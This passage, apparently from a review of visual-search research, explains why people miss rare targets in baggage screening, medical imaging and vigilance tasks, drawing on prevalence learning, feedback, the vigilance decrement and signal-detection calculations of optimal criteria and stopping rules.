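Even when prevalence is fixed, the number of targets in the last ten bags varies by chance. Ishibashi and colleagues used this variation to test whether people searched a bag for longer when the last ten had contained many weapons. They found no difference distinguishable from chance, whether they counted the last five, seven, ten or 20 bags.

Recent prevalence did matter in a larger set of data, from 20 people who had each searched for a T among Ls 600 times at 50% prevalence. They took about 2.8 milliseconds longer to answer "absent" for each percentage-point increase in prevalence over the last ten displays. Seven targets in those ten displays instead of three therefore added only about a tenth of a second.

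In the baggage search, raising the prevalence of a block from 6% to 94% added about 17.5 milliseconds per percentage point, roughly six times as much. If people judged prevalence from the last ten displays alone, the two figures should be similar. Their estimates seem to draw mostly on earlier displays, though the comparison is rough because the tasks differed and the effect of overall prevalence isn't linear. When Wolfe and Van Wert varied prevalence in a wave, the lag between those changes and people's responses to them suggested that people were averaging over about four dozen trials. Ishibashi and colleagues think it more plausible that each trial affects the next few most and that its influence then gradually fades.

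Phone-game data can reveal very small effects. In *A Precise Quantification of How Prior Experience Informs Current Behavior*, Kramer, Cox and colleagues (2022) found that people responded more efficiently the more the current trial resembled earlier ones, even in details they were probably ignoring. Callahan-Flintoft and colleagues followed up by using players' first nine bags in a level of Airport Scanner to predict their response to the tenth. Players who had seen the most targets found the next one about 65 milliseconds sooner than those who had seen the fewest, but took about 145 milliseconds longer to pass a harmless bag.

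Nine bags are enough to slightly change how people search. The analysis covered only correct responses, so it cannot show whether recent targets also prevent misses. More than half of the bags in these early levels contained a target, a much higher share than at a checkpoint.

### A simple updating rule

A standard learning rule has this kind of gradual fading:

new estimate = old estimate + rate × surprise

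The surprise is the trial's outcome (1 for a target, 0 for an empty display) minus the old estimate. The rate, between 0 and 1, sets how much a single trial counts. None of the experiments described here fitted this rule to people's misses, so the numbers below are only illustrative. They use a rate of 0.04, which weights past trials so that their average age is the same as in a simple average of the last 50 or so.

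Suppose a searcher starts out expecting a target in half of the displays, then sees 50 empty displays, one target and 11 more empty displays.

| Displays so far | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| 10 empty | 33% |
| 25 empty | 18% |
| 50 empty | 6.5% |
| 50 empty, then a target | 10.2% |
| 11 more empty | 6.5% |

The first empty display lowers the estimate by two percentage points, but the fiftieth lowers it by only 0.3, because by then an empty display is hardly a surprise. The target raises the estimate by 3.7 points, much more than a single empty display lowers it, but 11 empty displays are enough to cancel that increase.

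A rate of 0.04 may be too high. It gives the last ten displays about a third of the total weight, but the response times above suggest a share closer to a sixth, which would require a rate of about 0.02.

On the other hand, Hon and Jabar (2018), in *Learning in the Target Prevalence Effect*, found quick learning in a simpler task. People watched letters appear one at a time and pressed a key when they saw the target letter. When targets were uncommon (5%, 10% or 20% of letters), people responded more slowly to the second ten targets than to the first ten, and their speed then stayed about the same. Hon and Jabar concluded that people need to see about the same number of targets to learn any prevalence, however long those targets take to appear.

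Groups of ten targets are too coarse to establish this. At 5% prevalence, ten targets take about 200 trials, and under the rule above, 98% of the adjustment would be complete after 100. A second experiment is harder to reconcile with the rule. When prevalence jumped from 10% to 40%, response times settled within ten targets, or about 25 trials. Under the rule, only 64% of the adjustment would be complete by then. But people detected about 98% of the letters, so these results concern speed rather than misses. People may also learn at a different rate in a difficult search.

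### Telling people the odds

Lau and Huang tested whether an honest warning that the next display probably contained a target would cancel the effect of a long empty run, as it should if people simply acted on what they expected. In *The prevalence effect is determined by past experience, not future prospects* (2010), which Ishibashi and colleagues describe, one background colour meant that a target was 50% likely, and another meant that it was 10% likely. The colours changed how long people searched before answering "absent", but misses followed the overall prevalence, even in experiments where the colours were always accurate.

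Ishibashi and colleagues found a similar result with symbols that appeared before each bag. In a block with 20% prevalence, one symbol meant a 50% chance of a weapon and the other a 6% chance. In a block with 80% prevalence, the symbols meant 50% and 94%. The 15 volunteers had to work out the meanings themselves, and did so fairly well. They spent less time searching after the 6% symbol and more after the 94% symbol. But past experience still mattered, because "absent" answers after the 50% symbol were slower in the 80% block than in a block where every bag had a 50% chance.

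The symbols had no reliable effect on misses, but the experiment was poorly suited to detecting one. In the 20% block, only 4% of the bags both followed the 6% symbol and contained a weapon, or about 12 weapons per person. Ishibashi and Kita (2014), in *Probability Cueing Influences Miss Rate and Decision Criterion in Visual Searches*, later found that a cue to the target's probability changed the miss rate, the criterion and the time people took to answer "absent". Lau and Huang's title, which says that only past experience affects misses, now seems too strong.

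Telling people the prevalence for a whole block may work better than giving them a cue that changes with every display. Zhang and Houpt (2020), in *Exaggerated prevalence effect with the explicit prevalence information*, analysed data from 20 people who searched in blocks of 80 displays at prevalences from 10% to 90%. In some sessions people were told the prevalence in advance, and in others they had to learn it from the displays and the feedback. Stating a low prevalence strengthened the effect. People who were told the prevalence was low gave fewer "present" answers and stopped sooner than when they had to learn it. The difference shrank as prevalence rose and reversed when it was high. Zhang and Houpt had expected stating a low prevalence to weaken the effect, because people in gambling studies tend to give small stated probabilities too much weight.

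Slow learning could produce this pattern. Under the updating rule, a searcher who starts with an estimate of 50% and sees 80 displays at 10% prevalence has an average estimate of about 22% over the block. At 90% prevalence, the average would be about 78%. In both cases the searcher behaves as if prevalence were closer to 50% than it is, while a searcher who is told the true prevalence can adjust at once. If slow learning is the explanation, telling screeners the true prevalence would mostly make the low-prevalence effect appear sooner rather than prevent it.

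Instructions can have a lasting influence when people get no feedback. In *Great expectations*, Cox, Kravitz and Mitroff (2021) gave two groups of students the same 297 displays, each with one or two target Ts among Ls. They told one group to expect one or two targets per display, and the other to expect "0, 1, or 2". The figures below are for displays with a single, faint T.

| | Told "1 or 2" (45 students) | Told "0, 1, or 2" (39 students) |
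|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 83% | 70% |
| False alarm rate | 5.8% | 3.2% |
| Search time when they missed the T | 13.7 s | 9.4 s |

The gap was there from the beginning and did not reliably shrink over nine blocks. Cox and colleagues call this a self-fulfilling prophecy because students who thought some displays were empty gave up sooner and found fewer targets, which confirmed their belief. The updating rule shows how this could happen. A searcher who never learns about misses can only count the targets they find, so at 10% prevalence with a 30% miss rate, their estimate settles at 7% rather than 10%. If the lower estimate makes them miss more targets, it falls further.

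But the experiment doesn't show that the loop occurred. The students who knew that every display had a target also knew that stopping with nothing found had to be a mistake. Remembering the instructions could have been enough to keep them more thorough. The researchers also tested one group after the other instead of assigning students at random.

### Repetition and expectation

When targets are frequent, searchers also see them repeatedly. Finding one red T may make the next easier to recognise, whatever the searcher expects. *Examining differential effects of target and context repetition in visual search* reports that this benefit, called priming, lasts about five trials. Recent images can also mislead people. *Serial dependence in a simulated clinical visual search task* reports that, in a simulated medical search, wrong classifications were biased towards the previous object's category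 by up to 7%. This bias lasted up to 12 seconds and occurred only between similar objects.

Godwin, Menneer and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding the contribution of target repetition and target expectation*, separated repetition from expectation by alternating displays that had a 95% chance of containing a T with displays that had a 5% chance. For one group of volunteers, the T was always the same colour, so the frequent Ts gave them practice at recognising the rare ones. For the other group, the rare Ts were a very different colour from the frequent ones, so these volunteers seldom saw a T of that colour. Both groups had the same reason to expect a T on one display and not on the next.

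The low-prevalence effect appeared in both groups but was larger with two colours. In the two-colour group, when people looked directly at a T, their odds of reporting it were about eight times lower on the 5% displays than on the 95% displays. In the one-colour group, they were about 2.7 times lower. On the logarithmic scale the researchers used, the effect was about twice as large with two colours, and they suggest that repetition and expectation may contribute equally.

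That split is very approximate, because there were only 16 volunteers and each saw about 16 rare Ts. The finding that expectation had an effect at all is more secure. A running average over the last few dozen displays would have stayed near 50% throughout, so people could not have used it to expect a T on one display and none on the next. They must have kept separate estimates for the two kinds of display, which a single updating rule cannot produce. A regular alternation that people experience for themselves may be easier to use than a symbol whose meaning they have to remember.

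### When rarity makes people answer "present" more often

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) found that people answered "present" more readily as targets became rarer, the opposite of what the evidence so far suggests. They showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. After 200 dots, blue ones became rarer for some participants, who began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Participants who saw a steady share of blue dots did not change their answers.

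Levari and colleagues named this prevalence-induced concept change. When members of a category become rare, the category widens, and people count more borderline cases as members. The effect persisted when the researchers told people that blue dots would become rarer, and when they asked people to be consistent and paid them for it. When blue dots became more common, the category narrowed. Categories also widened in more complicated judgements. As threatening faces became rarer, people judged more of the neutral ones to be threatening, and as unethical research proposals became rarer, people playing the part of an ethics board rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

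Rarity also increases misses in tasks that show one object at a time, so the contradiction doesn't arise just because a dot in the middle of the screen needs no searching. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, suspected that feedback explained it. Levari's participants never learned whether they were right, whereas participants in most experiments on the low-prevalence effect find out after every trial.

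Lyu and colleagues had people judge whether dots were blue, 600 with feedback and 600 without. In each set, half of the first 200 dots came from the blue half of the colour range, but only 10% of the remaining 400 did. Once blue dots were rare, the 51 people whose answers they analysed became less likely to call a given dot blue with feedback and more likely to do so without it. Their sensitivity stayed largely the same.

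A second experiment, with 48 people and shapes that ranged from bumpy to rounded, gave the same result with one exception. People who did the part with feedback first stayed strict when the feedback stopped, rather than widening their category. They seem to have carried over what they had learned about how rare the targets were.

With feedback, people also sometimes rejected even the bluest dots. A small shift in the boundary between blue and purple would not cause these misses. People answered slightly faster too, so Lyu and colleagues think haste may account for some of them.

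### Why feedback could reverse the effect

Lyu and colleagues propose that people try to behave the same way at low prevalence as before, but can monitor their errors only if they get feedback. Without it, they know only how often they have pressed each key.

The calculation below shows why these lead to opposite results. It starts with a person who, at 50% prevalence, misses 20% of targets and has a 20% false alarm rate, and it keeps d′ at 1.68 throughout.

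| Per 100 cases | 50% prevalence | 10%, same cut-off | 10%, misses and false alarms made equal | 10%, "present" answers restored to half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses | 10 | 2 | 5 | 0.6 |
| False alarms | 10 | 18 | 5 | 41 |
| "Present" answers | 50 | 26 | 10 | 50 |
| Miss rate | 20% | 20% | 47% | 6% |
| False alarm rate | 20% | 20% | 5% | 45% |

When targets become rare and the cut-off stays where it was, a person who gets feedback is told of nine false alarms for every miss. If they want equal numbers of each, they will become stricter, and their miss rate will more than double. *False feedback increases detection of low-prevalence targets in visual search* (2012) also attributes the low-prevalence effect to this strategy. A person without feedback notices only that they are answering "present" half as often as before. If they attribute this to their own judgement rather than to the displays,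 they will become more lenient. In practice nobody would shift as far as the last column shows, but the direction matches what Levari and colleagues found.

False feedback can change people's answers even when it contradicts what is on the screen. In an experiment by Schwark and colleagues that contained no targets, false feedback led people to report targets more often, according to Zhang and Houpt. In the pooled analysis by Caruso and colleagues, trial-level feedback was associated with a larger shift towards answering "absent", which also fits the idea that searchers learn from feedback how rare targets are.

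### Whether the reversal holds outside colours and shapes

In a conference abstract, *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) reports the same comparison in a search for a T among Ls at 80% and 20% prevalence. With feedback, 106 people missed more Ts and gave up sooner when Ts were rare. Without feedback, another 98 people showed no reliable change in misses or in how soon they gave up, but they made more false alarms when Ts were rare.

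The low-prevalence effect can occur without feedback. It appeared in experiments without feedback by Fleck and Mitroff and by Dewis and colleagues. Lau and Huang also found it, in a study that Cox and colleagues list as having no feedback.

The differences between these experiments suggest some reasons. Fleck and Mitroff warned people that tools would usually be rare, so they had no reason to doubt a long run of "absent" answers. In the experiment by Dewis and colleagues, each person searched at only one prevalence and never saw targets become rarer, so they had no earlier rate of "present" answers to restore. The type of target probably matters too. A dot between blue and purple can reasonably be called either, while a hammer among toys is plainly a hammer once someone has seen it. Widening the category can't help a searcher who stops before reaching the target. But none of these explanations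 covers every result, because people widened the category of blue even after a warning, and Cox's Ts were not ambiguous in the way the dots were.

Professionals may not show the reversal either. Lyu and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which fingerprint examiners showed a clear low-prevalence effect when they received feedback on their print comparisons. Without feedback, prevalence did not shift their answers in either direction. Years of training may have given them a more stable idea of what counts as a match than people have of what counts as blue.

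### Jobs in which misses stay hidden

Most working searchers get only partial feedback. Cox and colleagues point out that an airport screener who pulls a bag aside can soon find out whether it contained anything prohibited, but one who lets a bag through finds out much later or not at all. Radiologists reading routine cases do not find out at the time whether they were right.

One-sided feedback of the kind screeners get could be worse than either extreme. In the example above, someone who kept the same cut-off at 10% prevalence would make 18 false alarms and two misses in 100 cases. With full feedback, they would hear about all 20 errors. A screener would hear about only the 18 false alarms, and would never learn from a reported miss that they had become too strict. Their estimate of prevalence would also be too low, because it would leave out every target they had missed.

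The experiments only allow predictions about jobs that give no feedback, and Lyu and colleagues note that the effects of delayed and incomplete feedback are unknown. Their results suggest that, without feedback, borderline cases could produce more false alarms as targets become rarer. Fleck and Mitroff's results suggest that people could still miss many obvious targets. A low rate of reported misses would be poor evidence against either prediction, since hardly anyone in these jobs is in a position to report misses.

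## Rare signals in studies of sustained watching

Radar operators also seldom learn what they have missed. During the Second World War, British airmen on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for the blips that marked German submarines. Although they were well trained and motivated, they missed more blips as a patrol went on, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies review of research on monitoring. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate.

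In Mackworth's clock test, published in 1948, people watched a hand step around a dial and responded to its occasional double steps. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour, then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Psychologists call this fall in detection during continuous watching the vigilance decrement. In later studies, it was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes. *Influence of Vigilance Performance on Lifeguard Gaze Behaviour* (Sharpe and Smith, 2024) found that lifeguards at every level of experience detected fewer drowning incidents as time went on, although the more experienced ones kept detecting them at a high level for longer.

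*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, recounts that Mackworth also found ways to reduce or remove the decline. A telephone call, a half-hour break and feedback on performance each helped, but urging people to be especially attentive did not.

### Time on watch and rarity

Laboratory tasks of this kind are long, and according to Grier (2003), typically only 2% to 5% of the events are signals. A poor hit rate at the end of a session could therefore come from the time spent watching, the rarity of the signals, or both. Researchers can measure the effect of time by comparing the beginning and end of a session, but to measure the effect of rarity they need to compare sessions with different shares of signals.

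The low-prevalence effect and the vigilance decrement could each occur alone. Someone who detected 90% of common signals and 70% of rare ones throughout each session would show only the low-prevalence effect. If their detection rate instead fell from 90% to 70% during every session, however common the signals were, they would show only the vigilance decrement.

Experiments that varied the share of signals suggest that rarity doesn't drive the decline in detection over time. Skinner, Ruacho and colleagues (2025), in *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, asked 56 people to watch a stream of images and respond to any that stayed on screen slightly longer than the rest. Detection declined over time whether these made up 10%, 15% or 20% of the images. That range is narrow, but *Signal Probability Effects on High-Workload Vigilance Tasks* (1996) compared 10% with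 35% in a demanding task, and sensitivity fell more over time when signals were common.

### Rows of disks

Early experiments often varied the number of signals per hour rather than prevalence, the share of events that are signals. Thirty signals an hour make up 5% of events if there are ten events a minute, but only 1.7% if there are 30 a minute. People also detect fewer signals when events come faster, even if the share of signals stays the same.

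In *Signal Probability and Vigilance*, Baddeley and Colquhoun (1969) showed participants a row of six disks every two seconds for 40 minutes. Participants responded if one disk was slightly larger than the others. Five groups saw these signals in 2%, 6%, 18%, 24% or 36% of about 1,200 rows, so the number of signals ranged from about 24 in the first group to 432 in the last.

People detected a larger share of the signals when signals were more common, but they also made more false alarms. Baddeley and Colquhoun concluded that signal probability had changed people's criterion for reporting a signal rather than their ability to tell signals from non-signals. Experiments with simulated baggage led to much the same conclusion nearly four decades later.

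Hits and false alarms also tended to fall during the session. On average, sensitivity did not change with time, while the criterion became a little stricter, especially in the groups with rare signals. The criterion differed much more between groups than it changed over time. As with later searches, d′ could stay steady despite some loss of ability.

### How practice can create a decline

People start a watch with some expectation of how common signals will be, which they may get from the practice session. Experimenters have good reason to include many signals in practice sessions, since people need to learn what a signal looks like. Colquhoun and Baddeley (1967), in *Influence of signal probability during pretraining on vigilance decrement*, found that people who had practised with frequent signals later detected more than people who had practised with rare ones, whatever the share of signals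 in the test itself. *Vigilance and Target Detection* lists several other studies with the same result.

If signals are rarer in the test than they were during practice, people should gradually become stricter about reporting them as they discover this. The example below follows a person whose sensitivity (d′) stays at 2.5. It assumes that they adjust their criterion until they report as many signals as they expect to occur. Signals make up 20% of events during practice but only 2% during the test.

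| Per 1,000 events | Practice | Start of test | Later in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals | 200 | 20 | 20 |
| Hits | 160 | 16 | 11 |
| False alarms | 40 | 48 | 9 |
| Total reports | 200 | 64 | 20 |
| Hit rate | 80% | 80% | 56% |
| Criterion (c) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.11 |

The person's hit rate falls by 24 percentage points, from 80% to 56%, though they are no more tired and no less able to see the signals. Someone who had practised with 2% signals would start at 56% and stay there. An experimenter who measured only hits would see a vigilance decrement in the first person but not in the second.

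Craig reanalysed 30 published studies in 1978 and found strong support for the idea that people begin by reporting too many signals, then bring their reports closer to the true number. But expectations cannot easily explain why a telephone call restores detection, because the call gives the watcher no new information about how common signals are.

The effect of practice also depends on the pace of events. *The event rate context in vigilance* (1977) describes an experiment in which people spent 20 minutes adapting to signals that made up 2.5% or 12.5% of events, at either six or 30 events a minute. People in the 2.5% group would have encountered only about three signals at the slow pace, which is very little to learn a probability from, compared with about 15 at the fast pace.

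### Lost sensitivity or lapses

A stricter criterion may not account for the whole decline. A 1995 meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions by See and colleagues found that sensitivity fell in most of them, with an average effect size of 0.73. Critics reply that false alarms are often so rare at the start of a watch that they can hardly fall any further. If only hits can fall, a stricter criterion will look like a loss of sensitivity.

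Lapses in attention can have a similar effect. Suppose an attentive person has a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%, then stops watching for a quarter of the time. The overall rates drop to 60% and 3.75%, so d′ appears to fall from 2.49 to 2.03 and c to rise from 0.40 to 0.76, even though neither changes while the person is watching.

When people must respond to every event, lapses show up as missing responses. In *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement* (2026), Skinner, Cook and colleagues had people judge each image in a stream as short or long, with 10% of them long. Over time, the criterion became stricter, but sensitivity (d′) did not reliably change. People also left more images unanswered, though this did not explain the criterion shift. In the 2025 experiment, where people responded only to targets, sensitivity fell as well. Unrecorded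 lapses could explain that difference, but the images and timings also differed.

The false alarm rate is hard to define in continuous watching because there is no natural count of the occasions on which a person could have raised a false alarm. Jane Mackworth, in *Decision Interval and Signal Detectability in a Vigilance Task*, examined how the assumed length of a decision affects d′. Ten false alarms in an hour give a rate of 1.4% if each decision lasts five seconds, but 0.28% if each lasts one second. With the same hit rate, d′ would be almost 0.6 higher in the second case.

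### Differences between watching and searching

The tasks differ in ways that determine how people can miss a signal.

| | Clock test | Rows of disks | Ordinary search | Continuous search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to see the signal | A moment | Two seconds at most | Usually until the person answers | Usually a few seconds |
| Places to look | One | Six | Several or many | Several or many |
| Separate cases | No | Yes, at a fixed pace | Yes, usually at the person's own pace | No |
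| Response required | To signals only | To signals only | To every case | To signals only |

A stricter criterion can cause misses in all four tasks. A momentary lapse of attention does the most harm when the signal is brief. Someone who looks away from the clock at the wrong moment misses the double step and can't see it again, while a baggage screener whose mind wanders can return to the same image. In 1971, the psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded that detection does not decline over a watch if the signals stay in view. Yet the low-prevalence effect is large in searches where the targets stay in view.

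A lowered quitting threshold matters most in ordinary search, where an "absent" answer usually ends the case. It does not apply to the clock test, where there is nothing to search. In the disk task, people could not bring up the next row early, but as Becker and colleagues point out, they might have stopped examining a row and waited for the next. A habit of pressing "absent" can cause misses only in tasks with an "absent" key. Poor guidance of attention matters only when there are several places to look, so it could contribute to misses in every task except the clock test.

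### Rare targets in continuous search

Lifeguards and surveillance staff have to search as well as watch. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* describes four experiments from 2022 that combined the two. In the first, students watched 35 disks that continually changed colour and pressed a key whenever one turned a particular green, which lasted two seconds. Each student did one 15-minute session with 60 targets and another with ten.

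The miss rate was 7.2 percentage points higher when targets were rare, and students also took longer to respond to the targets they found. In a fourth experiment, which used seven-minute sessions with either 42 or seven targets, the difference was 8.2 points. These effects are small compared with those in many ordinary searches. Estimates for any one person are also imprecise, because one miss in a session with ten targets changes the miss rate by ten points.

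In the first experiment, the order of the sessions made no detectable difference. If students had carried over their expectations, as people did in the studies of practice, those who began with frequent targets should have stayed more willing to report a target when targets became rare. However, the analysis included only 41 students, a small number for comparing the two orders.

False alarms did not fall when targets were rare, although Caruso and colleagues note that they typically do in ordinary search. The researchers suggest three possible reasons:

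- **Too few false alarms.** There were about four per session in the first experiment, and some may have been accidental keypresses. The researchers doubt that this could hide the whole effect.
- **Counts instead of rates.** A session with fewer targets has more time without one, so the same number of false alarms gives a lower rate. But this makes little difference here. If the 15 minutes are divided into three-second slices, 240 slices have no target in the frequent session and 290 in the rare one. Four false alarms then give rates of 1.7% and 1.4%.
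- **No occasion to guess.** In continuous search, nobody has to answer, so the educated guesses that add false alarms in ordinary search should largely disappear.

The third reason is the most persuasive, but a stricter criterion, which the researchers think caused the extra misses, should reduce false alarms even if nobody guesses. The average miss rate in the first experiment was 12.5%, so the two sessions had miss rates of roughly 9% and 16%. Under the equal-variance model, a criterion shift large enough to produce that difference should have cut four false alarms to about two. The data favoured no change by nearly four to one. The case for a stricter criterion therefore rests largely on this task's similarity to others.

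In an earlier experiment by Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, rarity raised the false alarm rate but not the miss rate. People monitored 108 squares whose colours kept changing, and some squares came close to the target colour without reaching it. The false alarm rate was about 60% when targets were rare and 20% when they were common. The 2022 researchers suggest that people who saw few targets had less chance to learn how targets differed from the close matches. The result also resembles prevalence-induced concept change.

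### One effect or two

People could still miss rare events because they become less alert when little happens. The flash-detection test in the fourth experiment, mentioned earlier, found no sign of this, but it had only seven flashes per session, and the evidence for no difference was weak, at about three to one. *The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task with dynamic scenes* reports another attempt to keep people alert, by having them respond to a red circle that sometimes flashed. The extra task did not reduce misses of rare events, and it narrowed the gap between rare and common events only by making people miss more of the common ones.

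Wolfe and Van Wert's search experiment with changing prevalence provides better evidence that the two effects are distinct. As targets became common again late in the session, people became more willing to report them, a reversal that time on task alone would not produce. Feedback also seems to act differently on the two effects. It reduced the decline in Mackworth's clock test, but in ordinary search with rare targets, trial-level feedback is associated with a larger shift towards answering "absent".

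The low-prevalence effect and the vigilance decrement are not completely separate. Dewis and colleagues argue that mind wandering contributes to misses in ordinary search too. Also, watchers who gradually learn that signals are rare will become stricter about reporting them as a session goes on. This adjustment appears as a low-prevalence effect when researchers compare sessions, and as a vigilance decrement when they compare the beginning of a session with its end.

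## Whether missing rare targets is a rational response to the odds

People who require more evidence before reporting a target as they learn that targets are rare may be responding rationally to the odds. In Scientific American, Wolfe calls it "entirely reasonable" to put little effort into looking for lions in a city park. He does not think the same of bombs and cancers, which are also rare, because missing one matters so much. To judge whether people miss too many rare targets, we need to know how many they would miss if they made the best possible use of what they saw.

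### The best criterion for a single decision

After searching a display, a person has to answer "present" or "absent". The likelihood ratio, L, is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the display contained a target than if it did not. If p is the prevalence, the odds of a target before looking are p / (1 − p). By Bayes' rule, the odds after looking are L times that.

A wrong "present" answer is a false alarm and a wrong "absent" answer is a miss. "Present" has the lower expected cost whenever L is greater than

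β = [(1 − p) / p] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

If the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, L equals e^(d′x), where x is how far the evidence lies above the midpoint between the curves. Setting this equal to β gives the best criterion:

c = ln(β) / d′

*Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* gives the same formula and notes that the effects of odds and payoffs on the best criterion add together. A large penalty for misses can therefore lower the criterion by as much as rarity raises it. The table shows the best criterion for someone with a d′ of 2.

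| Prevalence | Cost of a miss | Best c | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Same as a false alarm | 0 | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | Same as a false alarm | 1.10 | 54% | 1.8% |
| 1% | Same as a false alarm | 2.30 | 90% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 99 times a false alarm | 0 | 16% | 16% |

If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the ideal searcher shows an extreme low-prevalence effect. At 1% prevalence, they miss nine of the ten targets in 1,000 displays and raise a false alarm about once every 2,000 displays. That is barely better than answering "absent" every time without looking, which would miss all ten. Keeping the criterion at zero would be far worse for this searcher, because it would reduce the misses to one or two but raise about 157 false alarms. It would be the best choice for someone willing to accept 99 false alarms to avoid one miss.

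A rise in a person's miss rate is not enough to show that they are being irrational. We also need to know how harmful misses and false alarms are, and how well the person can tell targets from non-targets.

### The best time to stop

The same reasoning applies to deciding when to stop searching. *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability* examines how long people should keep searching when they have found nothing, and notes that checking every possible location may take too long in a busy airport or a disease screening programme.

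Suppose that a searcher finds a target, if there is one, at a constant rate r, so that finding it takes 1/r seconds on average. They never mistake anything else for a target. After t seconds without success, the probability that a target remains is

q = p·e^(−rt) / (p·e^(−rt) + 1 − p)

Another second of searching finds the target with a probability of about r·q. It is worth spending as long as r·q multiplied by the cost of a miss exceeds the cost of a second. Since q keeps falling while the search fails, the searcher should stop when it reaches a set level, θ:

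θ = cost of a second / (r × cost of a miss)

The share of targets they miss is then

m = [θ / (1 − θ)] × (1 − p) / p

The table uses a level of 0.1%. If finding a target takes three seconds on average, this level suits someone who would search for 50 minutes to avoid one miss.

| Prevalence | Best search time, in multiples of the average finding time | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.9 | 0.1% |
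| 10% | 4.7 | 0.9% |
| 2% | 3.0 | 4.9% |
| 1% | 2.3 | 9.9% |
| 0.1% | 0 | 100% |

The miss rate rises about a hundredfold as prevalence falls from 50% to 1%, although the searcher's standards have not changed. In every row, an "absent" answer has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong. A passenger boarding a plane might care most about that figure, since it is the chance that a cleared bag contains a bomb. But for a patient who has cancer, the chance of being missed is the miss rate. As prevalence falls, the ideal stopping rule keeps the error rate of "absent" answers steady by letting the miss rate rise.

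This formula has the same form as the earlier one for the quitting threshold in Chun and Wolfe's model, with θ / (1 − θ) in place of a / b. A searcher who moved the threshold by one fixed step after each miss and another after each correct "absent" answer would therefore end up with the ideal miss rates, if the sizes of the two steps suited the costs. The searcher would not need to know the prevalence or calculate anything.

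The constant rate is a fair approximation for some long searches. In *Effects of magnification modes and location cues on visual inspection performance*, 28 people inspected images for an average of more than five minutes each, and the times they took to find targets fitted an exponential curve well (R² = .946), as a constant rate predicts. But the fitted curve begins about 50 seconds into the search, so the rate was not constant from the start.

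In a short, orderly search, stopping partway may not be rational. If someone checks items one by one in random order, never returns to an item and always recognises the target, each failure makes the next item slightly more likely to be the target. If the search was worth starting, it is therefore worth finishing, so the best choice is to check every item or none. Stopping partway makes sense when people check the most likely places first or lose track of where they have looked.

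### How far people shift

Fleck and Mitroff's averages, worked out earlier, can be compared with the ideal criterion. Their volunteers had a d′ of about 3.73 at every prevalence. The last row of the table shows the costs that would make the volunteers' actual criterion ideal.

| | 50% prevalence | 10% prevalence | 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers' c | 0.59 | 0.99 | 1.37 |
| Best c for the fewest errors | 0 | 0.59 | 1.04 |
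| Implied cost of a false alarm, relative to a miss | 9.0 | 4.4 | 3.4 |

Between 50% and 2% prevalence, the volunteers' criterion rose by 0.78, only three-quarters of the rise of about 1.04 that would have minimised errors. But their criterion was still too strict at every prevalence, because it was already 0.59 at 50% prevalence, where the error-minimising value is zero. At 2% prevalence, the volunteers missed 31% of targets, compared with the 21% they would have missed using the error-minimising criterion.

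Measured by total errors, participants did best when tools were rare, although the miss rates alone would not suggest it. At 2% prevalence they made 6.8 errors per 1,000 displays, compared with an ideal of 5.9. At 50% prevalence they made about 54, compared with an ideal of 31.

The implied costs are also odd. Fleck and Mitroff had asked people to miss nothing "dangerous", but the volunteers behaved as if false alarms were worse than misses. The implied cost of a false alarm relative to a miss also fell from 9.0 to 3.4 as tools became rarer, although the consequences had not changed. Someone who followed the formula with fixed costs would have become stricter than these people did.

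*When visual search target is rare*, a conference abstract, also reports that searchers' criteria were stricter than optimal. Describing the same low prevalence in different ways did not change accuracy or response times. The abstract contrasts these results with prospect theory, which holds that people making risky choices give small probabilities too much weight, a bias that would make searchers too lenient.

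This result does not contradict the evidence that criteria shift too little, because a criterion can shift too little and still be too strict. That evidence is easier to interpret in simpler tasks. In *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026) asked 319 people to judge which of two squares contained more dots. Sometimes a cue told them that one side was three times as likely to be right. At other times the two sides were equally likely, but a correct answer on one side earned three points instead of one. The best criterion is ln(3) / d′ in both cases. These are the median results for cues in one direction, shown before the dots.

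| | Actual c | Best c |
|---|---|---|
| One side three times as likely | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| One side worth three times as much | 0.19 | 0.69 |

People shifted their criterion, c, about three-quarters of the ideal distance in response to the odds, much like Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers, but less than a third of the ideal distance in response to points. The cues were right on only 66% of trials, although people had been told 75%. For the real odds, the best c would have been about 0.46, so people shifted slightly too far. But they got no feedback that could have shown them this, so it seems fairer to judge them by the odds they were told.

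### Why the shift falls short

People's criterion shifts fall further short of the ideal when the evidence is poor. *Suboptimal but intact integration of Bayesian components during perceptual decision-making in autism* reports that criteria lay further from the optimum at lower contrast, equally so in people with and without autism. This is partly because the ideal shift is proportional to 1 / d′, so it becomes very large when people can hardly tell whether a target is present. At 10% prevalence with equal costs, someone with a d′ of 0.5 should have a criterion of 4.4, which in practice means answering "absent" every time. Few participants are willing to ignore what they see to that extent.

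Another possibility is that people aim for similar numbers of misses and false alarms, as *False feedback increases detection of low-prevalence targets in visual search* proposes, rather than the fewest errors overall. In the earlier example of that strategy, the miss rate rose to 47% at 10% prevalence, whereas minimising errors would have raised it to 68%. Someone using the strategy would therefore seem to adjust too little to prevalence when compared with the ideal, because they are pursuing a different goal.

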